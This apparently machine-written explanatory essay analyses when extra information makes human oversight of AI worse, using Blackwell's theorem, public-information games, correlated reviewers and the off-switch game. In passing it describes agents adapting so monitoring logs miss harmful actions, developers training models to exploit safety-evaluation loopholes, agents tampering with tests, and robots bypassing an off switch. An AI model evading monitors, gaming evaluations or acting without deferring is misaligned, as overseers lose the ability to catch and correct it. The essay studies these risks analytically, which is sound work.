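# When More Information Makes Human Oversight of AI Worse

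## When is more information certain to help an overseer?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does so that they can correct or stop it when something goes wrong. Examples include a radiologist who checks the output of scan-reading software and a programmer who approves or rejects the commands of a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs by itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which somebody has the job of monitoring the system and intervening, and considers it effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or milder. The person with that job is the overseer.

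The European Union's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems. According to the Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk systems under Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

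Much of the effort to support overseers rests on the belief that a person who sees more will decide at least as well as a person who sees less. The statistician David Blackwell proved a version of this in the early 1950s, but his proof depends on assumptions that people who build oversight tools rarely check.

### What an overseer does and sees

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes, and the intervention changes what the overseer monitors next. In their hospital example, a radiologist notices that the software has raised a false alarm, judges that it endangers the patient, and overrides it. A clinical safety officer watches error trends across many patients and may ask for the software to be withdrawn from some uses.

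Overseers get information in several forms. A dashboard summarizes performance over many cases. An explanation gives reasons for a single output, for instance by highlighting the part of a scan that triggered a warning. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A monitoring log records the system's actions, tool calls and outputs for later review. An approval request pauses an agent so that a person can decide whether it may go ahead.

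Software developers have used agents heavily for longer than most professions, and researchers know most about their habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, and reviewed the result, but they spent very little effort watching it run. Most never opened the reasoning trace unprompted, and those who looked at logs or traces mostly skimmed them.

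Practitioners reported more diligence in a later survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Of the 115 surveyed, 73.9% said they review an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% said they check its reasoning trace, logs or path through the task. Of the 107 who answered the questions on approval requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. These figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how diligent people are. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, since a developer can ignore a trace while the agent is running and open it afterwards when something looks odd.

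*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says overseers cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends combining approval at chosen points with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds limits on how many requests each reviewer should face, and tools for searching and summarising what agents have done.

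Overseers mostly ask for more information. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted permanent records or audit logs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI grader's marks on 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating. Afterwards they wanted, among other things, more insight into how the grader reached its decisions.

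### An overseer who must approve or block

In the simplest version of the job, an agent proposes an action and the overseer approves or blocks it. In this example, one action in five is harmful. Approving a harmful action leads to 10 hours of repair work, blocking a safe one leads to 1 hour, and a correct decision leads to none.

An overseer with no further information has to treat every action alike. Approving everything gives an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 per action, and blocking everything gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. So the best policy is to block everything, which is safe but makes the agent useless.

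The overseer now also has a monitoring log that flags 90% of harmful actions and 10% of safe ones. The flag is a signal, meaning something observable whose probability depends on the fact the overseer wants to know. Much of what overseers see barely meets this definition. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, describes a request to run the command "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine whatever the script contains, so reading the request carefully does little to distinguish a harmless script from a destructive one.

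The log's flag does separate them. An ideal overseer responds to it by Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability by exactly the amount the new evidence warrants. Bayes' rule gives that amount:

P(harmful | flag) = P(harmful) × P(flag | harmful) / P(flag) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

P(harmful | no flag) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03

Approving has the lower expected loss when 10p < 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm, so the threshold is p = 1/11, or about 0.09. The overseer should therefore approve the actions the log leaves unflagged and block the rest. Under this policy, 2% of all actions are harmful but approved, which adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 to the expected loss, and 8% are safe but blocked, which adds 0.08. The log therefore reduces the expected loss per action from 0.80 to 0.28, a gain of 0.52.

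This is an average, so a signal that helps overall can still lead to a disastrous decision. In those 2% of cases, the overseer approves something harmful that an overseer without a log would have blocked.

### Blackwell's theorem

The figure of 0.52 depends on the costs and on how common harm is. Blackwell wanted a way to compare signals that depends on neither.

We can write a signal as a table with one row for each state of the world and one column for each reading. Each row holds the probabilities of the readings in that state, so it sums to 1. With "flag" as the first column, the log, μ, has the row (0.9, 0.1) for harmful actions and (0.1, 0.9) for safe ones. Suppose the overseer sees only a faulty dashboard, ν, which reverses the log's reading one time in four. The dashboard flags a harmful action with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, and a safe one with probability 0.3.

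The dashboard is the log plus noise. Formally, ν = μQ, where the rows of Q, (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), give the probabilities of the dashboard's readings for each reading of the log. Statisticians call ν a garbling of μ. One signal is more informative than another in the Blackwell order if adding noise to the first can produce the second.

The theorem connects this with what signals are worth. Let p be the overseer's initial probabilities and u(a, θ) the payoff of action a in state θ. An overseer who always picks the best action after seeing reading s can expect

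V(μ; p, u) = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | s]

and the theorem is that

ν = μQ for some Q, if and only if V(μ; p, u) ≥ V(ν; p, u) for every p and every u.

If one signal is a noisy copy of another, no ideal decision-maker does better on average with the copy, whatever the stakes. If neither is a noisy copy of the other, which one is better depends on the stakes.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved that a noisy copy is never better than the original. It also proved the converse for problems with two states, such as harmful and safe, but left the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credited the statisticians Sherman and Stein with proving the general case for signals with finitely many readings, then gave a new proof without that restriction.

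*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) and QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* both give a short proof of the half of the theorem that matters most for oversight. Suppose someone has a good rule for acting on the dashboard. An overseer with the log can read it, flip the reading at random one time in four, and apply the same rule. This produces the same decisions with the same probabilities in each state, so it does equally well on average. An overseer with the log can therefore always match one with the dashboard, and may do better. In the extreme case of no information, Q turns every reading into the same blank screen, and an overseer with a signal can match one who sees nothing by ignoring it.

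The converse is harder to prove. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give a geometric argument, which uses the set of all patterns of behaviour that a signal makes possible. A pattern gives the probability of each action in each state. If ν is not a noisy copy of μ, then ν permits some pattern outside the set for μ. A plane separates that pattern from the set, and the plane's coefficients can serve as payoffs. A decision-maker with those payoffs does strictly better with ν than with μ.

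The shape of the overseer's expected loss also shows why information has a positive value. For an overseer who can approve or block, the lowest expected loss at a probability of harm p is the smaller of 10p and 1 − p. Its graph is a tent that peaks at p = 1/11. Reading the log moves the overseer's belief from 0.2 to either 0.69 or 0.03, and Bayes' rule ensures that these two beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, still average 0.2. Because the graph is a tent, the weighted average of the losses at the two beliefs is never above the loss at their average. Here that weighted average is 0.28, while the loss at 0.2 is 0.80.

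By the theorem, more information never hurts an ideal overseer on average, but it can easily fail to help. When the faulty dashboard shows no flag, the probability of harm is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.097, which is still above the threshold of 0.091. The overseer should therefore block everything, just as it would without the dashboard. The dashboard carries real information about harm but has no value for this decision. The 2022 lecture notes give another example, in which the odds are even, both errors are equally bad, and an instrument is right 75% of the time. A second independent reading from that instrument adds nothing to the first. If the readings agree, the decision stays the same, and if they disagree, the odds are even again and neither choice is better.

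The order also doesn't rank every pair of signals. Suppose a more cautious log flags 99% of harmful actions, but also 30% of safe ones. With the original losses, it does better than the first log, with an average loss of 0.26 against 0.28. If the loss from approving a harmful action were only 2, the first log would do better, with an average loss of 0.12 against 0.24. Neither log is a noisy copy of the other, so which one is more informative depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

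When an overseer gets a second log rather than replacing the first, the pair ranks at least as high as either log alone, because the overseer can always ignore one. Designers of oversight tools usually have this case in mind when they add another panel to the screen, and it's where the theorem seems most reassuring.

### What the guarantee assumes

Drawing on earlier work, Faas and colleagues list what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Blackwell's theorem concerns the knowledge and assumes the rest. It also makes four assumptions about how the overseer gets that knowledge and what happens to it.

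The theorem assumes a single decision-maker, who reads the signal and picks the action, and that nobody else's behaviour depends on what that person knows. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) proves that more informative data can do harm when a fixed rule chooses the action instead of someone free to choose the best one. For example, if company policy is to approve whatever the faulty dashboard leaves unflagged, the expected cost is 0.06 × 10 + 0.24 = 0.84, which is worse than the 0.80 from blocking everything without a dashboard. The next section covers groups whose members react to one another's information, and the one after it covers an overseer and an AI that want the same thing, a setting with its own version of the theorem.

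One condition is that the source does not react to being observed. The 90% and 10% in the log's table must stay the same once somebody starts acting on the log. Suppose that, after enough blocked actions, the agent changes how it works so that the log flags only half of its harmful actions. An overseer who still trusts the old figures then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 + 0.08 = 1.08 per action, again more than with no log. Two later sections examine such reactions, first where a principal (the party that wants a task done) watches an agent in the economist's sense (the party that does it), and then in AI models whose reasoning someone monitors.

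One condition is that the overseer updates their beliefs correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that, within a broad class of ways to revise beliefs, only Bayes' rule makes extra information never harmful and sometimes useful. The sections on reviewers' judgement and on explanations cover how real people depart from Bayes' rule.

The proof assumes that the overseer can read every signal and ignore the useless ones without effort. But the first log is worth at most 0.52 per action, so if the effort of reading an entry outweighs that, an ideal overseer would not read it. The section on alerts and logs covers what happens when there is more than anyone can read.

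### Four meanings of "worse"

People who claim that a tool made oversight worse can mean different things. They may mean that the overseer's accuracy fell, so a smaller share of decisions was right. They may mean that the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong or harmful AI outputs that a reviewer approves, rose. They may mean that the total payoff fell, with each error weighted by how bad it is. Or they may mean that the AI defers less, acting on its own more often when it could have waited for the overseer's decision.

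The approve-or-block example is enough to show that the first three are distinct. The last row of the table assumes that errors in the two logs are independent.

| What the overseer does | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 20% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Approves everything | 80% | 100% | 2.00 |
| Follows the faulty dashboard | 70% | 30% | 0.84 |
| Follows the first log | 90% | 10% | 0.28 |
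| Follows the cautious log | 76% | 1% | 0.26 |
| Makes the best use of both logs | 95% | 11% | 0.24 |

An overseer who switches from blocking everything to following the faulty dashboard becomes far more accurate, but the cost rises. Switching from the first log to the cautious one lowers both accuracy and cost.

In the last two rows, an overseer who already has the cautious log also receives the first one and uses both perfectly. The false acceptance rate rises from 1% to 11%, yet the overseer is better off. With the cautious log alone, the best policy was to block every flagged action, even though more than half of those actions were safe. With both logs, the best policy is to block only the actions that both flag, which lets through many more safe actions and a few more harmful ones. An experimenter who measured only false acceptances would report that the extra log had damaged oversight.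 That would be a mistake given the costs in the example, but it might be correct if the true cost of a harmful action were much higher than 10.

The payoff can also improve when the agent defers less often. Suppose the overseer uses the first log, and the agent can recognise half of the safe actions with certainty and carries those out without asking. It now defers on 60% of actions instead of all of them. The loss falls from 0.28 to 0.24 because the overseer no longer blocks any of the actions the agent carries out alone. But this improvement depends on the agent's certainty being justified. If one in fifty of those actions is harmful, the loss rises to about 0.31, and the overseer has no chance to stop the harmful ones.

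## How can information that everyone shares leave a group worse off?

Blackwell's theorem depends on the overseer being free to ignore a signal. In a group that freedom is incomplete, because a reviewer can ignore the team's dashboard but can't make colleagues ignore it, and their actions affect what the reviewer should do.

Game theorists therefore distinguish what people know from what they know about one another's knowledge. *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors* (Koessler, 2000) defines a fact as common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In one example, three children each wear a red hat and can see the other two hats but not their own. Every ten minutes a teacher asks whether they know the colour of their own hat, and a child who answers correctly leaves the room. Nobody can answer until the teacher announces that at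 least one hat is red. All three children already knew this, but the announcement makes it common knowledge, so each can now draw conclusions from the others' silence. After three rounds they have all worked out their own colour and left. Figures on a control room's wall dashboard become common knowledge in the same way, which they would not if each operator received them in a private email.

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) use a series of examples in *'I Don't Want to Know !'* to show that when information reaches people who affect one another, it can help everyone, help only the person who receives it, help only the person who doesn't, or hurt everyone.

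### News that arrives before people insure each other

Smith and Jones work for the same employer. Both know that at the end of the year one will lose the job and finish with nothing, while the other will be promoted and finish with 100. Each is equally likely to be promoted. Since both dislike risk, they agree that the winner will pay the loser 50. Rasmusen (2009), who uses this example in lecture slides on game theory, says they should refuse to listen if an outsider offers to reveal the result before they make the agreement.

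After the news, the winner would have no reason to sign. If the utility of wealth is its square root, each of them can expect:

with the agreement: √50 ≈ 7.07

after early news: ½√100 + ½√0 = 5

A guaranteed 25 would also give a utility of 5, so the news is as bad for each of them as losing half of the guaranteed 50. Their joint wealth is 100 either way, so the harm comes only from losing the chance to share the risk.

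If a rumour naming the loser is right 75% of the time, the two can still trade, but on fair terms the person it names can secure only 25 and the other 75, for an average utility of 6.83. If the rumour is right 90% of the time, the average falls to 6.32. A more informative rumour therefore leaves them worse off in expectation, but the reverse holds for a lone overseer. The difference arises because spreading out beliefs lowers the average of any quantity whose graph bulges upwards. In the approve-or-block example that quantity was the overseer's loss, and here it is utility.

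Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers people who trade claims to corn before they know whether the next season will be good or bad. In the simplest case, they all own the same claims, and each has an expected utility of 9.54. Somebody who secretly knew how the season would turn out could raise this to 10.21 by trading at the old prices, or to 10.88 by speculating before the news spread. If everybody hears the news before trading, prices adjust, nobody changes what they consume, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Each person would therefore pay to learn the news secretly, even though it is worthless to the community.

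When people own different mixes of claims, the announcement does harm because it makes some of them rich and others poor before they can insure. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

The harm disappears if people trade first and hear the news afterwards. It shrinks, and may turn into a gain, if they can use the news to produce more. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone has an investment that can yield 2.5 units of corn in either a good season or a bad one, and they must choose the season in advance. Public news lets them all choose correctly. Later work has found both harm and benefit. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) credit Schlee with proving that public information has negative value in any risk-sharing economy that behaves like a single representative person. They study firms competing in a market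 and find classes of industries in which public information has positive value.

Insurance against AI harm has the same structure. Suppose two hospitals use different AI triage products, and both know that one has a serious fault but not which. The hospital with the faulty product stands to lose its 100 in compensation claims. If they agree to share the loss, each keeps 50. But if a testing laboratory names the faulty product before they agree, the hospital with the other product won't sign.

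But the unlucky hospital can now withdraw the product. If that saves it more than about 17 of the 100, early news is better than insurance without news, because a saving of 17.2 gives an expected utility of ½√100 + ½√17.2 ≈ 7.07, the same as insurance. The hospitals do best if they sign the insurance agreement first and test afterwards. With a saving of 17, each ends up with about 58 and a utility of about 7.65. The agreement would have to oblige the unlucky hospital to withdraw the product after a bad test, since that hospital keeps only half of what it saves.

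The argument also doesn't favour secrecy when one side is already better informed. Rasmusen notes that people may be willing to trade only because they don't fear that the other side knows more. If a developer knows about a fault and the insurer suspects this, a published test may make insurance easier to buy. So the case for keeping AI evaluations secret is weak, and it rests only on an analogy. Hirshleifer's model assumes perfect and costless markets, but real insurers may refuse to cover a new technology until they have more data about its failures.

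### Common knowledge among rivals

Shared news can also hurt people who have no insurance to lose, if they learn from it how to exploit one another. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies an outsider, called the maven, who has information that matters to the players of a game and can influence the result by choosing what to reveal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper for the point that new common knowledge can leave every player worse off when their interests compete.

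In an invented example, two AI developers must pass the same safety evaluation to win customers. The evaluation has one loophole, which is equally likely to be in its coding tests or its dialogue tests. Each developer can compete honestly or train its model to exploit one of the two sets of tests.

- If both are honest, each gets 3.
- If one exploits the right set and the other is honest, the exploiter gets 4 and the honest developer gets 0.
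- If both exploit the right set, each gets 1.
- A developer who tries to exploit the wrong set gets caught and loses 10.

While nobody knows where the loophole is, exploiting a set at random against an honest rival gives an expected payoff of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so both developers stay honest and get 3. Then an auditor, playing the maven, publishes the location. Exploiting the loophole now gives 4 instead of 3 against an honest rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a dishonest one. Both developers therefore exploit it, and their payoffs fall from 3 to 1. Each would have paid the auditor to say nothing, but would have paid more to be the only one told. Publishing the location would do no harm if the auditor closed the loophole first.

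In that example, telling both developers in private would do the same damage as publishing. Koessler describes a case in which the harm comes specifically from common knowledge. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each get one year if both stay silent and three years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets four years. In a single round, each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If they play repeatedly, each has a reason to stay silent, since confessing may provoke the other to confess later. But if it is common knowledge that there will be exactly ten rounds and that both players are rational, both will confess in the tenth. Staying silent in the ninth round then can't prevent a confession in the tenth, so both confess in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each serves 30 years in total instead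 of 10. If both know the facts but aren't sure what the other knows, cooperation can survive.

Two companies that warn each other about faults in their AI agents might be in a similar position, and publishing an end date for the arrangement could undermine it. This is also an analogy, and it fits competing companies better than colleagues who share a dashboard, because colleagues mostly want the same outcome.

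When the players do want the same outcome, the theoretical case for sharing information is much stronger. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identify a class of games in which every player benefits from more information. According to Emmons and colleagues, this class includes common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward. The result applies to games in which everyone moves once and at the same time. The next section covers games in which an overseer and an AI act over several steps.

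More information can leave a group worse off even when its members want roughly the same outcome. Suppose two operators must both press a button to stop an AI system, and an operator who presses alone gets blamed, which hurts that operator more than a successful stop would help. The first operator sees an alarm and sends a message, which gets lost with a small probability ε. If the second operator's computer sends a confirmation, the first operator's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, neither operator ever presses the button, however many confirmations arrive. Koessler credits this result to Rubinstein (1989).

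A first operator who has seen the alarm but received no confirmation knows that either the message or the reply was lost. The message is more likely to have been lost, with probability 1/(2 − ε), because a reply can only get lost if the message arrived. The colleague therefore probably doesn't know about the alarm, so the first operator doesn't press. A second operator who has received only one message reasons that the first operator probably never got the reply, and so doesn't press either. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so neither operator presses, however many confirmations they exchange.

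If the system sends one message and no confirmations, the problem goes away. The first operator presses on seeing the alarm, the second presses on receiving the message, and they succeed with probability 1 − ε. A standing order to press immediately also works, as long as both operators obey it. Sharing the blame equally works too, because then neither gains by leaving the other to act alone. If the alarm sounds in a room where both can see each other, it is common knowledge from the start, so a shared display is better than separate alerts for this kind of task.

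### Reviewers who want to match their colleagues

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) presents the best-known model of harmful public information. In it, everyone updates correctly, but people want their choices to be close to one another's as well as to the truth. That alone can make public information harmful, without any insurance or loophole. Morris and Shin had central banks and financial markets in mind, but the model also applies to a team of reviewers.

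Let θ be the true risk that an AI agent poses, on some numerical scale. Each of a large number of reviewers reads a separate sample of the agent's logs and forms a private estimate xᵢ. They all see the same dashboard, which gives a public estimate y. Every estimate equals θ plus an independent random error. Precision means one divided by the variance of the error, and it is α for the dashboard and β for each private estimate. Reviewer i then reports a number aᵢ and receives

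uᵢ = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

Here Lᵢ is the average squared distance between reviewer i's report and everybody else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ across the team. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching colleagues. Because the formula subtracts the team average, one reviewer's gain from matching is another's loss. These gains and losses cancel out, so the team's welfare W depends only on accuracy and equals minus the average of (aᵢ − θ)².

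Each reviewer does best by reporting a blend of two guesses, with weight 1 − r on the expected risk and weight r on the expected average report. Solving for reports that are all best responses to one another gives a single equilibrium:

aᵢ = [αy + β(1 − r)xᵢ] / [α + β(1 − r)]

A reviewer who cared only about accuracy would weight the two estimates by their precisions, α and β. A reviewer who also wants to match colleagues puts less weight on the private estimate, because the dashboard is a better guide to what other people will report. With α = 2 and β = 16, for example, a reviewer's best guess of θ puts 89% of the weight on the private estimate. The best guess of what colleagues think on average puts 79% on it, and the best guess of what colleagues think *their* colleagues think puts 70% on it. Each further step of this reasoning shifts more weight to the dashboard.

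Morris and Shin derive the expected welfare as

W = −[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

The figures below use r = 0.75 and β = 16. The last column gives the welfare that the same information would produce if every reviewer cared only about accuracy.

| Dashboard precision α | Weight on the dashboard | W in equilibrium | W if reviewers sought only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no dashboard) | 0% | −0.0625 | −0.0625 |
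| 2 | 33% | −0.083 | −0.056 |
| 4 | 50% | −0.078 | −0.050 |
| 8 | 67% | −0.0625 | −0.042 |
| 16 | 80% | −0.0425 | −0.031 |

At α = 2, the dashboard should get 11% of the weight but gets 33%, which leaves the team a third less accurate by this measure than it would be with no dashboard. The team doesn't recover its original accuracy until α = 8. Better private estimates always help, and a better dashboard always would too if there were no private estimates.

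Raising the dashboard's precision lowers welfare only when α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β, which never happens if r is half or less. The right-hand side is largest at r = 0.75, where it equals β/8, so more precision can lower welfare only if the public source is less than an eighth as precise as each person's private source. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model therefore favours transparency except in very special circumstances. Svensson added that when public and private information are equally precise, welfare is higher than with no public information. This follows from the formula for every value of r, and the last row of the table is an example.

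In *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply to Svensson, Morris, Shin and Tong called his comment an important contribution that opened a debate about the size of the effect. Svensson has the stronger case in that debate, but the one-eighth limit applies only to a small improvement in an existing dashboard. A team deciding whether to have a dashboard at all needs to compare welfare with and without one. The two are equal when α = (2r − 1)β, and a dashboard is worse than none whenever α is lower than that. At r = 0.75, a dashboard is worse than none if it is less than half as precise as a reviewer's own reading.

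The model also assumes that agreement is worth nothing to the team as a whole. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, analysed a wider class of games. They found that a wish to match others always makes people respond more strongly to public information, but whether this is wasteful depends on how much coordination benefits the group compared with how strongly individuals pursue it.

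Suppose instead that disagreement in the example does real harm, perhaps because reviewers who set inconsistent limits for the same agent create work for everyone. We can model this by removing L̄ from the payoff. Individuals behave exactly as before, but the team's average loss is now 0.109 without a dashboard and 0.063 with the weak one at α = 2. The same dashboard that made the first team worse off helps this one, and this team would do even better if its members relied on the dashboard more.

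A team can also do best by putting less weight on the public estimate than each member would when working alone. Morris and Shin describe an example by Radner in which this happens because two team members suffer an extra loss when they err in the same direction. Oversight is often similar, since a second reviewer is there to catch what the first missed.

Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other is the clearest way to create a high r. An employer might do it because agreement is easier to measure than the truth. The model predicts harm only if agreement counts for more than accuracy and the dashboard is imprecise compared with what reviewers learn for themselves. For estimates of an ordinary error rate, precision grows in proportion to the number of independent cases. If each reviewer reads 80 cases and r is 0.75, the dashboard is worse than no dashboard only if it provides less information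 than 40 independent cases would. A dashboard that summarises thousands of cases is well above that threshold.

It may fail on other questions, though. A dashboard can show very precisely how often an agent's code passes its tests but almost nothing about whether the agent has tampered with those tests. A reviewer who has read the logs may know much more about the tampering, and paying reviewers for agreement would do the most damage in such cases.

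Morris and Shin add that the damage may grow if private information takes effort to acquire. People who give their own estimates little weight have little reason to improve them, so reviewers with a shared dashboard may stop reading the logs. The application to AI reviewers is still a prediction from a model of financial markets.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A group can lose accuracy even if nobody cares about matching anybody. Suppose three reviewers vote on whether an AI's output is correct. Half of the outputs are wrong, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Each reviewer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

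0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Now the company adds an automated verdict to everyone's screen, and the verdict is right 75% of the time. When it conflicts with a reviewer's own judgement, the odds that it is right are 0.75 × 0.3 to 0.25 × 0.7, which gives it about a 56% chance of being right. A reviewer who wants to be right should therefore follow it every time. All three do, and each improves from 70% to 75%. But they now always vote the same way, so the majority is also right only 75% of the time, which is less often than before the verdict was added.

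The chance that all three reviewers are wrong together rises from 2.7% to 25%. This matters for any organisation that requires several signatures on a dangerous action, because the signatures are supposed to make a joint mistake rare. The gap in accuracy also widens as the group grows. A majority vote of eleven independent reviewers would be right 92.2% of the time, while eleven who follow the verdict would still be right only 75% of the time.

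The verdict contains information the group could use. If one reviewer followed the verdict and the other two used their own judgement, the majority would be right 80.5% of the time. The best possible rule would overrule the verdict only when all three reviewers independently disagreed with it, and would reach 81.6%. The example doesn't contradict the result on common-payoff games, because reviewers who cared about the group's decision, and could agree on how to vote, would gain from the verdict. These three each try to be right individually, which is also how most employers would judge them.

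Morris and Shin make a similar point about numerical estimates. When n people's reports are averaged, their private errors tend to cancel out, but the error in a shared source remains no matter how many people report. Suppose each person puts weight K on a private estimate with precision β and the rest on a shared estimate with precision α. The average then has an expected squared error of K²/(nβ) + (1 − K)²/α, which is smallest at K = nβ/(α + nβ). If the two sources are equally precise, a person working alone should weight them equally, but a group of three reviewers does best if each member puts three quarters of the weight on the private estimate. If the three weight the sources equally instead, the group's expected squared error is a third larger.

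Reviewers can lose their independence just by seeing one another's decisions, even without an automated verdict. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people who decide in sequence start to copy those before them and ignore their own information. Morris and Shin trace the idea to two 1992 papers, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani and colleagues.

Suppose reviewers vote one after another, each is right 70% of the time alone, and everyone can see the earlier votes. The first reviewer votes on private judgement. The second does too, if we assume that people trust themselves when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two agree, the third should vote with them regardless of private judgement, because two opinions outweigh one. The third vote then adds no new information, so the fourth reviewer and everyone after are in the same position. If the first two disagree,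 their votes cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

With three reviewers, the majority is right 78.4% of the time whether or not they see one another's votes. With eleven reviewers voting in turn, the majority is right 84.3% of the time if they see the earlier votes and 92.2% of the time if they don't. The later reviewers are individually more accurate than they would be alone, but nine or ten matching votes may reflect the opinions of only two people. A manager who treats those votes as independent is making an error called correlation neglect, which the section on reviewers' judgement covers.

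Experiments on group estimates support part of this. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let them revise their answers after seeing other people's. The answers became more alike and the students more confident, but the group's estimate didn't become more accurate. But in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that group estimates improved when people exchanged answers in a network with no dominant member. A single dashboard that everybody watches is closer to a network with one dominant member.

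An AI-written summary is a shared source of this kind, even when it contains no verdict. Suppose three reviewers read the same summary of what an agent did. In 20% of cases the summary omits something essential, such as a deleted file, and all three reach the wrong conclusion. In the other 80% it makes the case clear enough that each reviewer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each reviewer is now right 72% of the time, up from 70%, but the majority is right 0.8 × 0.972 = 77.8% of the time, down slightly from 78.4%. Adding reviewers barely helps, because the group can't be right more than 80% of the time. If the summary failed in only 10% of cases, the majority would be right 87.5% of the time, and the company would be right to use it.

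Morris and Shin note that private signals in real life often have elements in common. This applies to reviewers who open the logs themselves but search them with the same AI tool. To measure the error these reviewers share, an organisation has to count how often they are wrong about the same cases, because the size of that error can't be calculated from each reviewer's accuracy.

More direct evidence comes from AI systems that review other AI systems, which the Singapore Consensus recommends as a supplement to human approval. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues compared many language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A panel of three similar judges may therefore be little better than one judge, and may be most lenient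 towards the errors its members share.

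## Can informing the overseer make a well-meaning AI defer less?

When an overseer and an AI want the same outcome, neither has a reason to exploit what the other learns. If both play optimally, giving the overseer more information doesn't lower their shared payoff. But it may lead the AI to ask for permission less often, and if the overseer reasons imperfectly, it can also lower the payoff.

### An AI with an off switch

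*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person; announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch; or switch itself off. The robot wants whatever the person wants, but it isn't sure how much the action is worth to the person. If the action isn't taken, both get a payoff of 0.

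Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once gives an expected payoff of 2. If the robot waits, and the person knows the true value and decides rationally, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the value of information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

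The result is weaker when people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good gets 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10e from waiting, so it should wait only if e is below 0.05. When both errors are equally bad, as here, the robot should wait only if the person errs less often than the robot would if it acted alone.

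A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

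### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the overseer knows everything the AI knows, which is rarely true of people overseeing coding agents. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each side private information. The AI still acts, waits or shuts down, but if it waits, the overseer decides without seeing what the AI saw.

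If the AI's information is only a noisy copy of the overseer's, the AI can always wait for the overseer and lose nothing, and if the overseer's information is a noisy copy of the AI's, the AI never needs to wait. Garber and colleagues show that between these extremes, giving the overseer more information can make the AI wait less.

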